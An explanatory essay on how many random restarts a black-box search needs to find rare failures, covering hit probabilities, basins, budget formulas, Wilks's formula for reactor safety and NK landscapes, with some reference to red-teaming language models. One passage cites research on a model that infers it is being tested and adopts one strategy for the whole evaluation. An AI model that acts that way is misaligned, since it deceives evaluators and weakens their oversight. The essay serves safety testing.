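# How many random restarts a black-box search needs to find rare worst-case behaviour

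## What a random-restart search does and what it is asked to find

A random-restart search, also called multistart, looks for the highest or lowest value of a function that has many separate peaks or valleys. It repeats a simple local search from many random starting points and keeps the most extreme result. A single local search stops at the first solution that no small change improves, and that solution may be far from the best one. Starting again somewhere else gives the search another chance to find a better solution.

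Safety testers use the same method to look for bad behaviour. Their function measures how badly a system behaves on a given input, for instance how close a simulated car comes to a pedestrian, or how harmful a grader finds a chatbot's reply. They usually cannot work this out from the system's design. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss et al., 2020) calls a system a black box if its internal model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and includes large neural networks in this category. A black-box search uses only the system's inputs and outputs. Most of the difficulty arises because the number of restarts needed depends on a quantity the tester cannot see.

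### The algorithm

The search takes place on a landscape. Verel, Ochoa and Tomassini (2011), in *Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes with Neutrality*, define a landscape as a set of possible solutions, a rule for which of them are neighbours, and a number for each. In a failure search the solutions are inputs to the system and the number is the severity of what the system does with them. One run goes like this:

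1. Draw a starting input at random.
2. Measure the severity there and at each neighbouring input.
3. If some neighbour has a higher severity, move to the highest one and go back to step 2.
4. If none does, stop. The current input is a local optimum. Record it with its severity.

The tester then draws a new starting input and repeats the search, carrying nothing over from the previous run. After n runs, including the first, the tester keeps the highest severity recorded. Papers differ in how they count runs. *Random Restarts in Global Optimization* (Hu, Shonkwiler and Spruill, 1994) numbers the first draw 0, so its counts are one lower.

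### Counting basins on a line of 100 inputs

For example, 100 inputs might be arranged in a line and numbered 1 to 100, with each input's neighbours being the ones directly to its left and right. Severity has four peaks and falls by a fixed amount with every step away from a peak.

| Inputs | Number of inputs | Peak at | Severity at the peak | Fall per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 40 | 23 | 50 | 1 |
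| 41–75 | 35 | 60 | 70 | 2 |
| 76–80 | 5 | 78 | 95 | 30 |
| 81–100 | 20 | 90 | 55 | 2 |

A run from input 45 climbs through 46, 47 and so on to 60, where it stops with a severity of 70. A run from input 75 also ends at 60. Input 76 is on the slope of the worst peak, but its severity is only 35, compared with 40 at input 75, so the search moves toward 60 instead.

A peak's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which the local search ends at that peak. *Complex-network analysis of combinatorial spaces* (2012) gives this definition and measures a basin's size by counting its points. When no neighbours are tied, every input belongs to exactly one basin, so the four basins here have 40, 35, 5 and 20 inputs.

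The hit probability, θ, is the chance that a single run ends in the target, meaning whatever the tester is looking for. If the target is the worst input on the line, a run hits it exactly when it starts at one of the five inputs from 76 to 80. With uniform random starts, θ = 5/100 = 0.05. The height of the peak does not affect θ, so with the same basin, the search would find input 78 equally often whether its severity was 95 or 95,000.

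If the local search itself involves chance, a starting point no longer belongs wholly to one basin. Verel and colleagues consider a search that picks at random when several neighbours tie. Each starting point then has some probability of ending at each peak, and the size of a peak's basin is the sum of these probabilities over all starting points. The hit probability becomes the average chance that a run ends in the target, with each starting point weighted by the chance of drawing it.

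θ depends on the local search as well as on the system under test. If the search on the line looks two inputs to either side, runs that start from 75 and 81 also reach the steep slope and climb it. The worst peak's basin then grows from 5 inputs to 7, and θ rises to 0.07 with no change to the system.

θ also depends on how the tester draws the starts. Hu and colleagues showed that uniform draws are the safest choice for a tester who knows nothing about the function. Any input might be the only start that works, and in the worst case it is the one the tester is least likely to draw. Uniform draws over 100 inputs give each a chance of 1/100, so the worst case takes 100 runs on average. A tester who favours some inputs must draw others less often, and if one of them has a chance of only 1/200, the worst case doubles to 200 runs. Knowledge of where failures cluster is still worth using. Many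 systems also have no obvious uniform distribution. Random prompts for a chatbot, for example, have to come from some generator, so θ depends on the generator too.

### Runs that make no moves

Plain random sampling is the limiting case in which a run stops before its first move, as the textbook section *Local Search* describes it. The starting point itself must then lie in the target, so the chance of hitting input 78 drops from 0.05 to 0.01. Conversely, Addis and Leyffer (2004) point out in *A Trust-Region Algorithm for Global Optimization* that a local search turns the function into a staircase with one flat step for each basin, and that multistart is uniform random sampling of this staircase. The same arithmetic therefore covers both methods. On the line, the staircase has the value 50 at 40 inputs, 70 at 35, 95 at 5 and 55 at 20.

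A run on this line, though, makes about 8 moves on average and measures the severity of about 11 inputs. Eleven plain random draws would find input 78 with a probability of about 0.10, twice that of the one run, so climbing is less efficient than random sampling here.

Local search is worthwhile where a basin is very large compared with the number of moves needed to cross it. Mendivil, Shonkwiler and Spruill prove an extreme case in *An analysis of Random Restart and Iterated Improvement for Global Optimization*, using the travelling salesman problem, the task of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. If the cities lie on a convex polygon and the local search improves a tour by reversing part of it, every starting tour leads to the shortest one, so θ = 1. Ten cities have 181,440 different tours, but a search that removes crossings needs at most 35 reversals.

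Repeatedly sampling a system that behaves randomly is another search without moves. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a tester can keep asking it. Each answer is a run, and θ is the chance that one answer shows the behaviour in question. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call this the elicitation probability of the query. It can be very small without being zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found queries for which a harmful answer appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

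### Three questions with different budgets

A tester may want to know how bad the behaviour can get, whether the system ever fails, or how often it fails in use. A number of restarts that is more than enough to answer one of these questions can be far too few to answer another.

Finding the worst possible behaviour means reaching the global optimum, which on the line has a hit probability of 0.05. When a run returns 95, the tester cannot tell from the record whether there is a higher peak elsewhere. Mendivil and colleagues treat finding the optimum and being sure of it as separate problems, except in tasks where the best possible value is known in advance. For example, if a harm score cannot exceed 1.0, the tester can stop after a run that scores 1.0.

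Finding out whether the system ever fails is usually easier than finding its worst failure. The tester sets a severity threshold, and any input that exceeds it counts. Corso and colleagues call this task falsification. With the threshold at 65, runs that end at input 60 count as well as those that end at input 78, so the hit probability θ is 0.40 instead of 0.05. The tester also recognises success at once. θ depends heavily on the threshold and would be 0.60 at 55 but only 0.05 at 80.

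The failure frequency is the chance that the system fails on an input from ordinary use, and it does not depend on the basins. Only eight inputs on the line themselves reach the threshold of 65, namely 58 to 62 and 77 to 79. Suppose that 99.9% of ordinary inputs fall between 1 and 40 and the rest are spread evenly over the other 60. The failure frequency is then 0.001 × 8/60, or about 1 in 7,500, while the hit probability is 3,000 times as large. But if half of ordinary inputs fell between 58 and 62, the failure frequency would be higher than the hit probability.

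Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Where World Models Break*, looked for inputs on which a world model, a network that predicts what will follow from an agent's actions, makes very bad predictions. On a grid of 12,016 valid inputs, 10.9% of searches with 64 random queries found an input past their failure threshold. That rate implies that roughly 0.2% of the grid lies past the threshold. They warn that a valid input need not be a common one, so this share does not measure how often the model would meet such inputs in deployment.

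Estimating a failure frequency also takes far more data than finding a failure. Among N ordinary inputs with failure frequency p, the expected number of failures is Np, and for small p its standard deviation is about √(Np). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(Np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 observed failures. At 1 in 7,500 that means 750,000 inputs. (With only 100 possible inputs a tester would simply measure them all, but real input spaces are too large for that.)

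Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate how often failures occur. It draws from a distribution in which failures are common, then weights each one to correct for how much rarer it is in reality. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates this way with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. But calculating the weights requires the probability of each sample under both distributions. For a restart search, the probability of ending at a given input depends on the size of its basin, which the tester does not know. The tester therefore cannot convert the failures that restarts find into a frequency.

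Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for language models: the highest elicitation probability among n queries, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once. Even the last applies to deployment only if the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

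### Finding a failure and finding nothing

A run that ends past the threshold proves that a failure exists, and anyone can try the input again. Corso and colleagues note that a safety property has the form "this bad event will not occur", so one concrete counterexample refutes it. The main caveat is that severity may vary from one trial to the next. Keeping the highest of many values then favours lucky draws, so the tester should repeat the trial. Shi and colleagues did this with random seeds that the search had not used.

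A search that finds no spike does not prove that there is none. Suppose that 20 runs on the line all start outside inputs 76 to 80, which happens in about 36% of 20-run searches. None of those runs measures inputs 77, 78 or 79. If the spike were replaced with a shallow dip, the record of the search would be exactly the same, so the tester cannot tell from the record which landscape is real.

Mendivil and colleagues observe that if the function can take any value at any point, only checking every point gives certainty. Törn, in *Global Optimization*, concludes that there is no hope of a proper stopping condition without some information about the size of the best optimum's basin, such as a lower bound. Randomness does not help either, because any search without global information about the function has an arbitrarily small probability of success on some functions, as Baritompa and Stephens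 (1996) show in *Global optimization requires global information*. Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in 1970: tests can reveal bugs but cannot establish their absence (quoted in a University of Washington lecture on testing).

I would be wrong to conclude that empty searches are worthless, and testers do not treat them that way.

Corso and colleagues write that confidence in a system grows with further sampling when no failure turns up. How much it should grow depends on an assumption about θ. Kaur (2026) gives the rule in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Let q₁ be the chance that one trial finds a failure if the system is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptably safe. Then n independent trials that find no failure multiply the odds that the system is unsafe by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. If a tester knew that any spike on the line would have a basin of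 at least five inputs, and that without a spike there was nothing to find, 20 empty runs would cut the odds of a spike to at most 36% of what they were. If the basin might cover only one input in a million, the same 20 runs would barely change the odds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that red teams, the groups that attack a system to expose its faults, often miss bugs, particularly when they have limited access or resources, so a lack of findings does not mean that the risk is low.

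### What independence requires

If each run misses with probability 1 − θ, the probability that all n runs miss, called the miss probability, is (1 − θ)ⁿ. This formula holds only if the runs are independent and have the same θ. Hu and colleagues state this condition for the starting points, which the tester must draw from the same distribution and independently of all other information, including the results of earlier runs.

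A real system also has to be in the same condition at the start of every run. Runs that look separate are linked if a chatbot keeps the previous conversation in memory or a simulator reuses its random seed. An update to the system halfway through the test changes θ.

Testers often give up independence on purpose. Rewriting the most promising earlier prompt, or spreading the starting points evenly over the space, may well find failures sooner, but (1 − θ)ⁿ is then no longer the probability that all n starts miss. Even drawing without repeats makes a difference in a small space. Any 96 different starting points on the line must include one from the worst peak's basin, whereas 96 independent draws have about a 0.7% chance of all missing it.

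Kaur raises a harder case, in which a model infers that it is being tested and adopts one strategy for the whole evaluation. Even if the tester drew every prompt separately, all the results then depend on that one decision, so extra runs add much less evidence than independent runs would.

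## How many runs a known hit probability calls for

Suppose, unrealistically, that a tester knows θ. Since n independent runs all miss with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ, the tester can set a budget by choosing an acceptable miss probability δ and solving (1 − θ)ⁿ = δ for n:

n = ln δ / ln(1 − θ), rounded up to a whole run.

A simpler formula can be worked out mentally. Since 1 − θ ≤ e^(−θ), it follows that (1 − θ)ⁿ ≤ e^(−nθ), so ln(1/δ)/θ runs are always enough. For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is very close to 3, so about 3/θ runs are enough.

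| θ | Mean runs to the first hit | Runs for a 5% miss probability | Runs for a 1% miss probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 2.9 | 7 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

The number of runs needed grows much faster with the target's rarity than with the required confidence. Cutting the miss probability from 5% to 1% takes roughly 50% more runs, while a target that is a tenth as likely to be hit takes ten times as many.

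The mean in the second column is 1/θ. A search needs more than k runs exactly when its first k runs all miss, which has probability (1 − θ)ᵏ, and summing these probabilities over k = 0, 1, 2, … gives 1/θ. The mean is a poor guide to how many runs to plan. Mendivil and colleagues show that, for small θ, a search that stops after 1/θ runs still misses 37% of the time, while 69% of that number is enough for an even chance of a hit. Past misses also don't reduce the expected number of runs still needed. If θ is 0.05, a tester who has had 59 misses still needs another 20 runs on average.

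If each run uses b evaluations of the system, the search needs b/θ evaluations on average. Lawrence and Otero-León (2026), in *The Double Entropy Fit Index (DEFI)*, apply this to restarts of CMA-ES, an optimiser that repeatedly samples candidates and refits its sampling distribution to the better ones. Their runs have b = 300, so a θ of 0.05 would mean 6,000 evaluations on average and 17,700 for a 5% miss probability. When runs differ in length, b is the average over all starting points, so a large basin with long climbs increases the number of evaluations the whole search needs, even if those climbs never reach the worst-case behaviour.

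### A web page with 512 layouts

In a small space, the tester should compare the work these runs take with the work of checking everything. *An Efficient Bandit Algorithm for Realtime Multivariate Optimization* (Hill, Nassif and colleagues, 2017) describes a system that Amazon used to choose the layout of a web page. The paper's simulated page has three slots with eight possible contents each, or 8³ = 512 layouts. Each run starts from a random layout. It picks a slot at random, tries all eight contents there and keeps the best, then repeats this step until no single change helps. A statistical model scores the layouts, so no customer has to see them. Of 1,000 runs, 35% reached the best layout.

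They write that five restarts find the best layout with a probability above 90%. With θ = 0.35, the probability is 1 − 0.65⁵ = 88.4% for five runs and 92.5% for six. The claim is right if "five restarts" means five more runs after the first, but their algorithm makes five runs in total. The extra run cuts the miss probability by about a third, from 11.6% to 7.5%, though one run more or less would make no noticeable difference in a budget of 299.

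A run took six rounds on average and tried seven new layouts in each, which comes to 42, or 43 with the starting layout. Hill and colleagues put five runs at a maximum of 208 layouts. (Five times 42 is really 210, and it is an average rather than a maximum.) That is already about 40% of the space. Climbing still earns its keep here, since 208 different layouts picked at random would include the best one only 41% of the time. But a 5% miss probability takes seven runs and about 300 layouts, and a 1% miss probability takes 11 runs and about 470. At that point the tester may as well score all 512 and be certain. (These counts include layouts that several runs visit, so a program that stores its scores would pay somewhat less.)

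The live version of the page had only 48 layouts, and on the model trained with real customer data a single run succeeded 93.7% of the time. In a search of five such runs, all five would miss about one time in a million. Hill and colleagues calculate that two runs, each cut off after 15 rounds, would have found the best layout with 95% probability for half the effort of an exhaustive search. This implies a θ of about 0.78 for each shortened run. Full runs took 24 rounds on average, so stopping at 15 saved effort but lowered the hit probability.

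### Why uniform starts are the safe choice

Hu and colleagues' proof that uniform starts are the safest holds for a space of any size N. If the draws are not uniform, some point has a probability below 1/N, because the probabilities add up to one. A function whose only good start is that point then takes more than N runs on average, while uniform draws average at most N runs for any function that has a good start.

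The condition they state is that, for every point, the family of possible functions includes one whose unique optimum lies there. The proof needs slightly more, because it also treats that optimum's basin as a single point. For example, three inputs in a row might have severities (2, 0, 1), (1, 0, 2) or (0, 1, 0). Each input is the unique worst case in one of these sets, so the stated condition holds. But always starting in the middle is better than starting uniformly at random, because a run from the middle input always climbs to the worst case, while a uniform start fails a third of the time on the first two sets.

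The result is exact for runs that make no moves, where only the target itself is a good start. With local search, it is best treated as advice for a tester who doesn't know where any start leads. In *Worst-Case Properties of the Uniform Distribution and Randomized Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, Bai, Tempo and Fu prove a similar result for random sampling of continuous functions with limited steepness. Any non-uniform distribution samples some region less densely than the uniform distribution does, and the peak might be there.

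### Sharing the runs among many machines

Independent runs can be split across machines. If m machines each make one run per round, a round succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ, so the mean number of rounds until the first success is 1/[1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ]. The speedup over a single machine is [1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ]/θ, which cannot exceed m or 1/θ.

Hu and colleagues report speedups that grow exponentially with the number of machines, but they leave out the first round and compare only the mean number of restarts after it. With θ = 0.1, one machine needs 9 restarts on average. Fifty machines need 0.0052, because at least one of them succeeds in the first round 99% of the time, so the speedup is 1,737. If the first round is counted, the mean falls from 10 rounds to 1.005, and the speedup for the same search is 9.95. The larger figure grows exponentially with the number of machines because its denominator,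 the mean number of restarts they need after the first round, shrinks towards zero. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the speedup is never exponential when the first round is counted, since every search takes at least one round.

Fifty machines also make about 50 runs to do what a single machine does in 10, but this waste mostly disappears when the target is rare. At θ = 0.001 the ordinary speedup from fifty machines is 48.8, so a tester looking for rare failures gets nearly the full fiftyfold reduction in waiting time. The total number of runs stays at 1/θ or a little more.

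Speedups above m are possible under the ordinary measure when runs vary a lot in length. A long, useless climb delays every later run when there is only one machine, but with many machines the other runs can continue. Hu and colleagues find such speedups in a model with continuous search times.

### What n empty runs rule out

A real tester usually doesn't know θ and has only n runs with no hits. The same formula then gives an upper bound on θ. If θ were so large that the chance of all n runs missing was below 5%, seeing no hits would be surprising. The bound is the value of θ at which (1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

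Doctors know this as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no cases of a complication in n patients, when n is above 30. For smaller n, the rule overstates the bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies* (Browne, 2022) suggests 3/(n + 1.7), which is within about 1% of the exact bound for n of 3 or more.

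For the line of 100 inputs, 20 empty runs give a 95% upper bound of 0.139 on the hit probability. That rules out a worst peak whose basin covers 14 or more inputs, but not the actual worst peak, whose basin covers five.

The 95% describes how often the method works. If θ is above the bound, a record with this few hits occurs less than 5% of the time. The probability that θ is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on which values of θ were plausible beforehand.

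It's also a mistake to use the bound as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that 95% upper bounds can backfire when people use them in later predictions or decisions to be conservative. After 100 runs without a hit, for example, the bound is about 0.03, and a tester who used it as the hit probability would predict a 95% chance of at least one hit in the next 100 runs.

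The bound applies to the hit probability of this search. It also applies to the failure frequency only if the runs are sampled at random from ordinary use.

### Fifty-nine runs of a reactor model

Nuclear engineers use the same arithmetic, which they call Wilks's formula. Wilks published the method in 1941, and the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought it into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to *Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* (2019). *A More Realistic Uncertainty Analysis Approach for the LOCA Safety Criterion* (Kloos and Pointner, 2016) describes one criterion for a reactor that loses its coolant. The fuel's metal cladding must stay at or below 1200 °C with a probability of at least 95%, and engineers must show this at a set level of confidence.

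To check it, they run a computer model of the accident 59 times, drawing new values for the uncertain inputs each time, and look at the highest temperature. The probability that all 59 results fall within the coolest 95% of possible outcomes is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So the highest result reaches or exceeds the 95th percentile in at least 95% of such exercises. If that result is below 1200 °C, the reactor passes. This is the same 59 as in the table because the target is the hottest 5% of outcomes. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) also lists stricter versions, with 299 runs for the 99th percentile at 95% confidence and 459 at 99% confidence.

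The formula works whatever the shape of the distribution, but it limits only how often further runs will exceed the highest value seen, not by how much. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* states that after 100 runs, no more than 4.7% of further runs will exceed that value, at 95% confidence. This figure comes from an interval that also has a lower limit. For the upper limit alone, the formula gives 3.0%.

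Pál, in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, calls it a remarkable weakness that repeating the runs can easily produce a higher limit. For a continuous output, the chance is exactly one half, since either set of 59 runs is equally likely to contain the highest of all 118 values. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* notes that using a lower-ranked result, such as the second highest, makes the limit steadier but requires more runs. With the second highest, the formula gives 93 runs instead of 59.

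The highest of 59 runs is also a crude estimate of the 95th percentile. In *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods*, Hallee and Metzroth (2017) tested it on a bell curve, where the true 95th percentile lies 1.645 standard deviations above the mean. The formula gave 2.313, about 41% too high. A bell curve has no maximum, so even this overestimate of the 95th percentile gives no information about the worst case.

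### The Tempo–Bai–Dabbene bound

Control engineers arrived at the formula from a different problem. They want a controller to work for every value of some uncertain physical parameters, and finding the true worst case is often computationally intractable. Tempo, Bai and Dabbene, in *Probabilistic robustness analysis*, instead draw N settings at random and keep the worst performance among them. If

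N ≥ ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − ε)),

then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no more than a share ε of all settings performs worse than the worst one drawn. This is the budget formula with ε in place of θ. For the guarantee to fail, every draw must miss the worst ε of the settings. For ε = 0.001 and δ = 1%, 4,603 draws are enough. Estimating the share of bad settings to within 0.001 at the same confidence would take about 2.6 million under the Chernoff bound, the standard result for that task.

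*Order Statistics and Probabilistic Robust Control* (Chen and Zhou, 2008) shows that N is the smallest sample size when results vary continuously, but that fewer draws can be enough when many settings give identical results. Restart searches give identical results because all the runs in a basin end at the same peak. On the line, runs end at 50, 55, 70 or 95, and only 5% end above 70, so a search meets the guarantee for ε = 0.05 once any run returns at least 70. Six runs achieve that with 95% probability, whereas the formula gives 59. But a search whose best result is 70 meets the guarantee without finding the worst input.

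Bai and colleagues give an example with a known failure. Their control system has four uncertain parameters, each between −0.5 and 0.5, and is stable if a certain number is negative. The number is negative in all 4,603 settings they draw at random, so they conclude with 99% confidence that at most 0.1% of the space is unstable. But they have worked out from the equations that stability fails wherever the first parameter equals exactly 0.01. That slice has no volume, so the guarantee is correct, but random draws have no chance of landing on the failure. The highest value of the number in their sample was −0.0000042, close enough to zero that a tester looking for failures would want to search nearby.

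The required number of draws does not depend on the number of parameters. Bai and colleagues explain that this is possible because the bound concerns a share of the space, and the same share is a larger region when the space is larger. Getting close to the actual worst setting is much harder. With ten parameters, a draw that comes within 0.05 of it in every parameter has to land in a box that fills at most 0.1¹⁰ of the space, or one part in ten billion. Getting the probability of missing that box down to 5% takes about 30 billion draws. A local search only has to start in the right basin, which may be far larger than the box.

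## How the shape of the landscape sets the hit probability

Suppose that the target is a ball of radius r and that its basin is a larger ball of radius R around it. A random draw has to land in the small ball, while a local search can start anywhere in the large one. In d dimensions a ball's volume is proportional to the d-th power of its radius, so climbing multiplies the hit probability by

(R/r)^d.

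A basin only twice as wide as the target gives a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in ten dimensions and about a million in twenty. For irregular shapes, the factor is the basin's volume divided by the target's.

In the ten-parameter example above, a random draw had to come within 0.05 of the worst setting in every parameter, and it took about 30 billion draws to bring the miss probability down to 5%. If every run that starts within 0.25 of the worst setting in every parameter climbs to it, R/r is 5 and the hit probability rises by a factor of 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, to 1/1,024. About 3,070 runs then give the same 5% miss probability. A run uses more evaluations than a draw, so the gain per evaluation is (R/r)^d/b, where b is the average number of evaluations in a run. With b = 1,000, the search needs about 3 million evaluations instead of 30 billion.

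A stricter definition of the target makes r smaller but doesn't change R. In ten dimensions, halving r multiplies the number of random draws needed by 1,024, while a local search only has to climb a little further. Devroye (1978), in *Progressive Global Random Search of Continuous Functions*, writes that the global part of a search mainly determines how fast it converges, and that hill climbing merely ensures accuracy. That fits the formula, although in ten dimensions hill climbing can reduce the number of random draws needed by a factor of millions.

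The basin's share of the whole space, θ, can also shrink exponentially as the number of parameters grows. The largest ball that fits inside a ten-dimensional cube fills 0.25% of it. In twenty dimensions it fills about one part in 40 million. A basin that covers half the range of each of d parameters has a θ of 2⁻ᵈ, which is about one in a billion at d = 30. Only the parameters that affect where a run ends count toward d. If only five of a system's 100 parameters matter for a given failure, and the basin covers half the range of each of those five, θ is 1/32 and 95 runs are enough for a 5% miss probability.

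### What destroys the gain

All of this assumes that severity rises towards the target from everywhere in the larger ball, which isn't true on a plateau. Deng and Scales quote the biologist Stuart Kauffman on the extreme case in *Characterizing the Topography of Multi-dimensional Energy Landscapes*: a "golf course" that is flat except for a single hole. A run that starts on the flat part stops where it began, so R is hardly larger than r.

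The MathWorks documentation page *Isolated Global Minimum* has a milder example, with a shallower well at (1, 1), a deeper one at (100,000, −100,000), and almost flat ground between them. If the deeper well's slope extended 2,000 units from its center and the starts came from a square 400,000 units wide around the origin, θ would be about 0.00008, and reducing the chance of missing the well to 5% would take about 38,000 runs. MathWorks recommends setting sensible bounds, among other remedies. A tester who knew which quarter of the square held the well could search only that quarter, which would take about 9,500 runs.

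Pass/fail scoring creates plateaus even where the system's behaviour has a slope. On the line of 100 inputs, runs reach a severity of 65 with probability 0.40. If the tester records only whether an input reaches 65, the eight failing inputs all score 1 and the others all score 0. A run then succeeds only if it starts on or right next to a failing input. Only 12 inputs qualify, so θ drops to 0.12. Such a run uses three evaluations to measure its start and both neighbours, whereas three random draws would find a failure with probability 0.22. It therefore helps to score a driving simulation by the distance to the pedestrian instead of by whether the car hit anyone.

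A local search does worse on a landscape that slopes away from the worst case than on a flat one. Suppose an input consists of 20 switches and severity is the number of switches that are on, except that having all of them off scores 21. The local search flips one switch at a time. From any start with two or more switches on, the best flip turns on another one, and the run ends with all 20 on. Only the all-off input and its 20 neighbours lead to the worst case, so θ is 21 in 1,048,576, or about 1 in 50,000. A typical run measures about 200 inputs, and 200 random draws would be roughly ten times as likely to include the all-off input.

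*Escaping Local Optima* (Friedrich, Kötzing and colleagues) concludes that restarts are better than larger search steps if the global optimum has a large basin, and that a large basin around a worse optimum is hard to escape. With the switches, nearly every restart lands in such a basin.

Landscapes can also be rough on a small scale while sloping the right way overall. *Randomized Algorithms*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, compares a curve with a few broad valleys to a jagged one. On the curve with broad valleys, a search that starts in the deepest valley finds the lowest point. On the jagged curve, each restart soon gets stuck in a small dip, and mixing a few random steps into the descent works better.

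### Do worse failures have larger basins?

Random restarts would find the most severe failures more easily if those failures had the largest basins. Most of the evidence on whether they do comes from NK landscapes, a family of artificial problems with adjustable ruggedness. An input is a string of N bits. Each bit contributes a random score that depends on its own value and the values of K other bits, and the string's score is the average of these contributions. With K = 0 there is one peak. With K = N − 1, flipping a single bit changes every contribution, so neighbouring strings have unrelated scores.

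*A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (Ochoa, Tomassini and colleagues, 2008) measured the basins exactly by climbing from every possible string of 16 and 18 bits, on 30 random landscapes for each setting. The average correlation between a peak's height and the logarithm of its basin size ranged from 0.81 to 0.87 across settings. For 18 bits and K = 8, the fitted line implies that a peak 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a basin about 17 times as large.

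The result doesn't depend much on how the search climbs. *First-improvement vs. Best-improvement Local Optima Networks of NK Landscapes* (2012) compares a search that takes the best available step with one that takes the first improvement it finds. For 16 bits, the correlation is above 0.8 for both searches for K up to 10.

But the highest peak still gets harder to find as K grows, because it has to share the space with more and more others. In both kinds of search, the size of its basin falls exponentially with K. Tanaka, Takadama and Sato (2026), in *Multi-objectivization Relaxes Multi-funnel Structures in Single-objective NK-landscapes*, show what this does to a stronger method called iterated local search. After each climb it flips two or three bits, climbs again, and keeps the new result if it is better. They made 1,000 runs on each of 30 landscapes per setting, with up to 32,400 evaluations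 per run. The table sets their success rates beside the counts from Ochoa and colleagues, all for 18 bits. (The two groups chose the K other bits differently, so the comparison is approximate.)

| K | Mean number of local optima | Strings per optimum | Iterated searches that found the best string |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 5,243 | 91.5% |
| 4 | 330 | 794 | 77.2% |
| 6 | 994 | 264 | 58.6% |
| 8 | 2,093 | 125 | 41.0% |
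| 10 | 3,619 | 72 | 26.5% |

There are only 262,144 strings of 18 bits, so 32,400 random draws would find the best one about 12% of the time. At K = 10, a search run with the same number of evaluations finds it little more than twice as often. Reducing the miss probability to 5% would take ten such runs, or 324,000 evaluations, which is more than checking every string would take.

On a completely random landscape, the average basin is tiny. A string of 16 bits is a local optimum if it beats all 16 of its neighbours, which happens with probability 1/17. That gives about 65,536/17 = 3,855 optima, and Ochoa and colleagues counted 3,868 on average. The average basin therefore has about 17 strings, which is as many as a run has to measure to find out whether its starting point is a peak. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) notes that when scores are random, the number of local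 optima tends to grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

More realistic problems can be easier to search. *Local Optima Networks of the Quadratic Assignment Problem* (2011) studies the task of placing facilities so that the heaviest traffic travels the shortest distances. Instances that resemble real ones have fewer local optima and a larger basin around the best solution than uniformly random instances do. Both kinds have many small basins and a few large ones.

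Ties in fitness between neighbours have mixed effects. When Verel and colleagues added them to NK landscapes, the basins became larger and fewer, but a peak's height was less strongly correlated with the size of its basin.

*Local Optima Networks* (2014) calls the link between height and basin size encouraging, since it suggests that hill climbing should find good solutions more easily. I would be careful about applying this to failure searches. A high peak in an NK landscape is high because many bits contribute well, and unless K is large, flipping one bit leaves most contributions unchanged, so neighbouring points are high too. If only one particular combination of inputs triggers a failure, the points around it need not be high. On the line of 100 inputs, the highest peak has the smallest basin.

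### The big valley

Ochoa and colleagues describe earlier studies which found that local optima are, on average, much closer to the global optimum than random points are, and also closer to each other. This pattern is called the "big valley", or the "central massif" when higher is better. Researchers have seen it in NK landscapes, the travelling salesman problem, graph partitioning and factory scheduling. Independent restarts don't use this pattern, because each new start ignores where earlier runs ended.

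A landscape may also have several such valleys. Tanaka and colleagues call a group of local optima a funnel if repeated small jumps and climbs from them lead to the same final peak. The number of funnels in their landscapes grows with K, though more slowly than the number of basins. At K = 2, the funnel containing the best string covers nearly 90% of the space. A funnel acts as a basin for iterated local search, so the restart formulas still apply, with θ now the chance that a whole iterated search ends at the best string.

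### Finding every optimum

A tester who wants to be sure of reaching the worst peak could try to find all of them. If there are N basins of equal size, n runs miss any given one with probability of about e^(−n/N), so the expected number of missed basins is N·e^(−n/N). Setting this equal to δ gives

n = N ln(N/δ).

With 50 equally likely basins and a failure probability of δ = 5%, finding all of them takes about 345 runs, compared with 149 for hitting one chosen basin. Reeves and Eremeev (2004) show how to calculate a confidence interval for the number of searches needed to find every optimum.

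Finding every basin takes far more runs when the basins are unequal, because the search isn't finished until it has hit the smallest ones. *Analysis of Local Search Landscapes for k-SAT Instances*, by Albrecht, Lane and Steinhöfel, describes and tests Garnier and Kallel's model of unequal basins. The model draws a random size for each basin from a gamma distribution with shape parameter γ, then divides by the total so the shares sum to one. A large γ makes the basins nearly equal and a small one makes them very unequal. At γ = 1 the sizes follow an exponential distribution, which is roughly what Ochoa and colleagues observed in NK landscapes. With N basins, the expected number missed after n runs is then N(N − 1)/(N − 1 + n). For 50 basins, getting this down to 0.05 takes about 49,000 runs, compared with 345 if the basins are equal.

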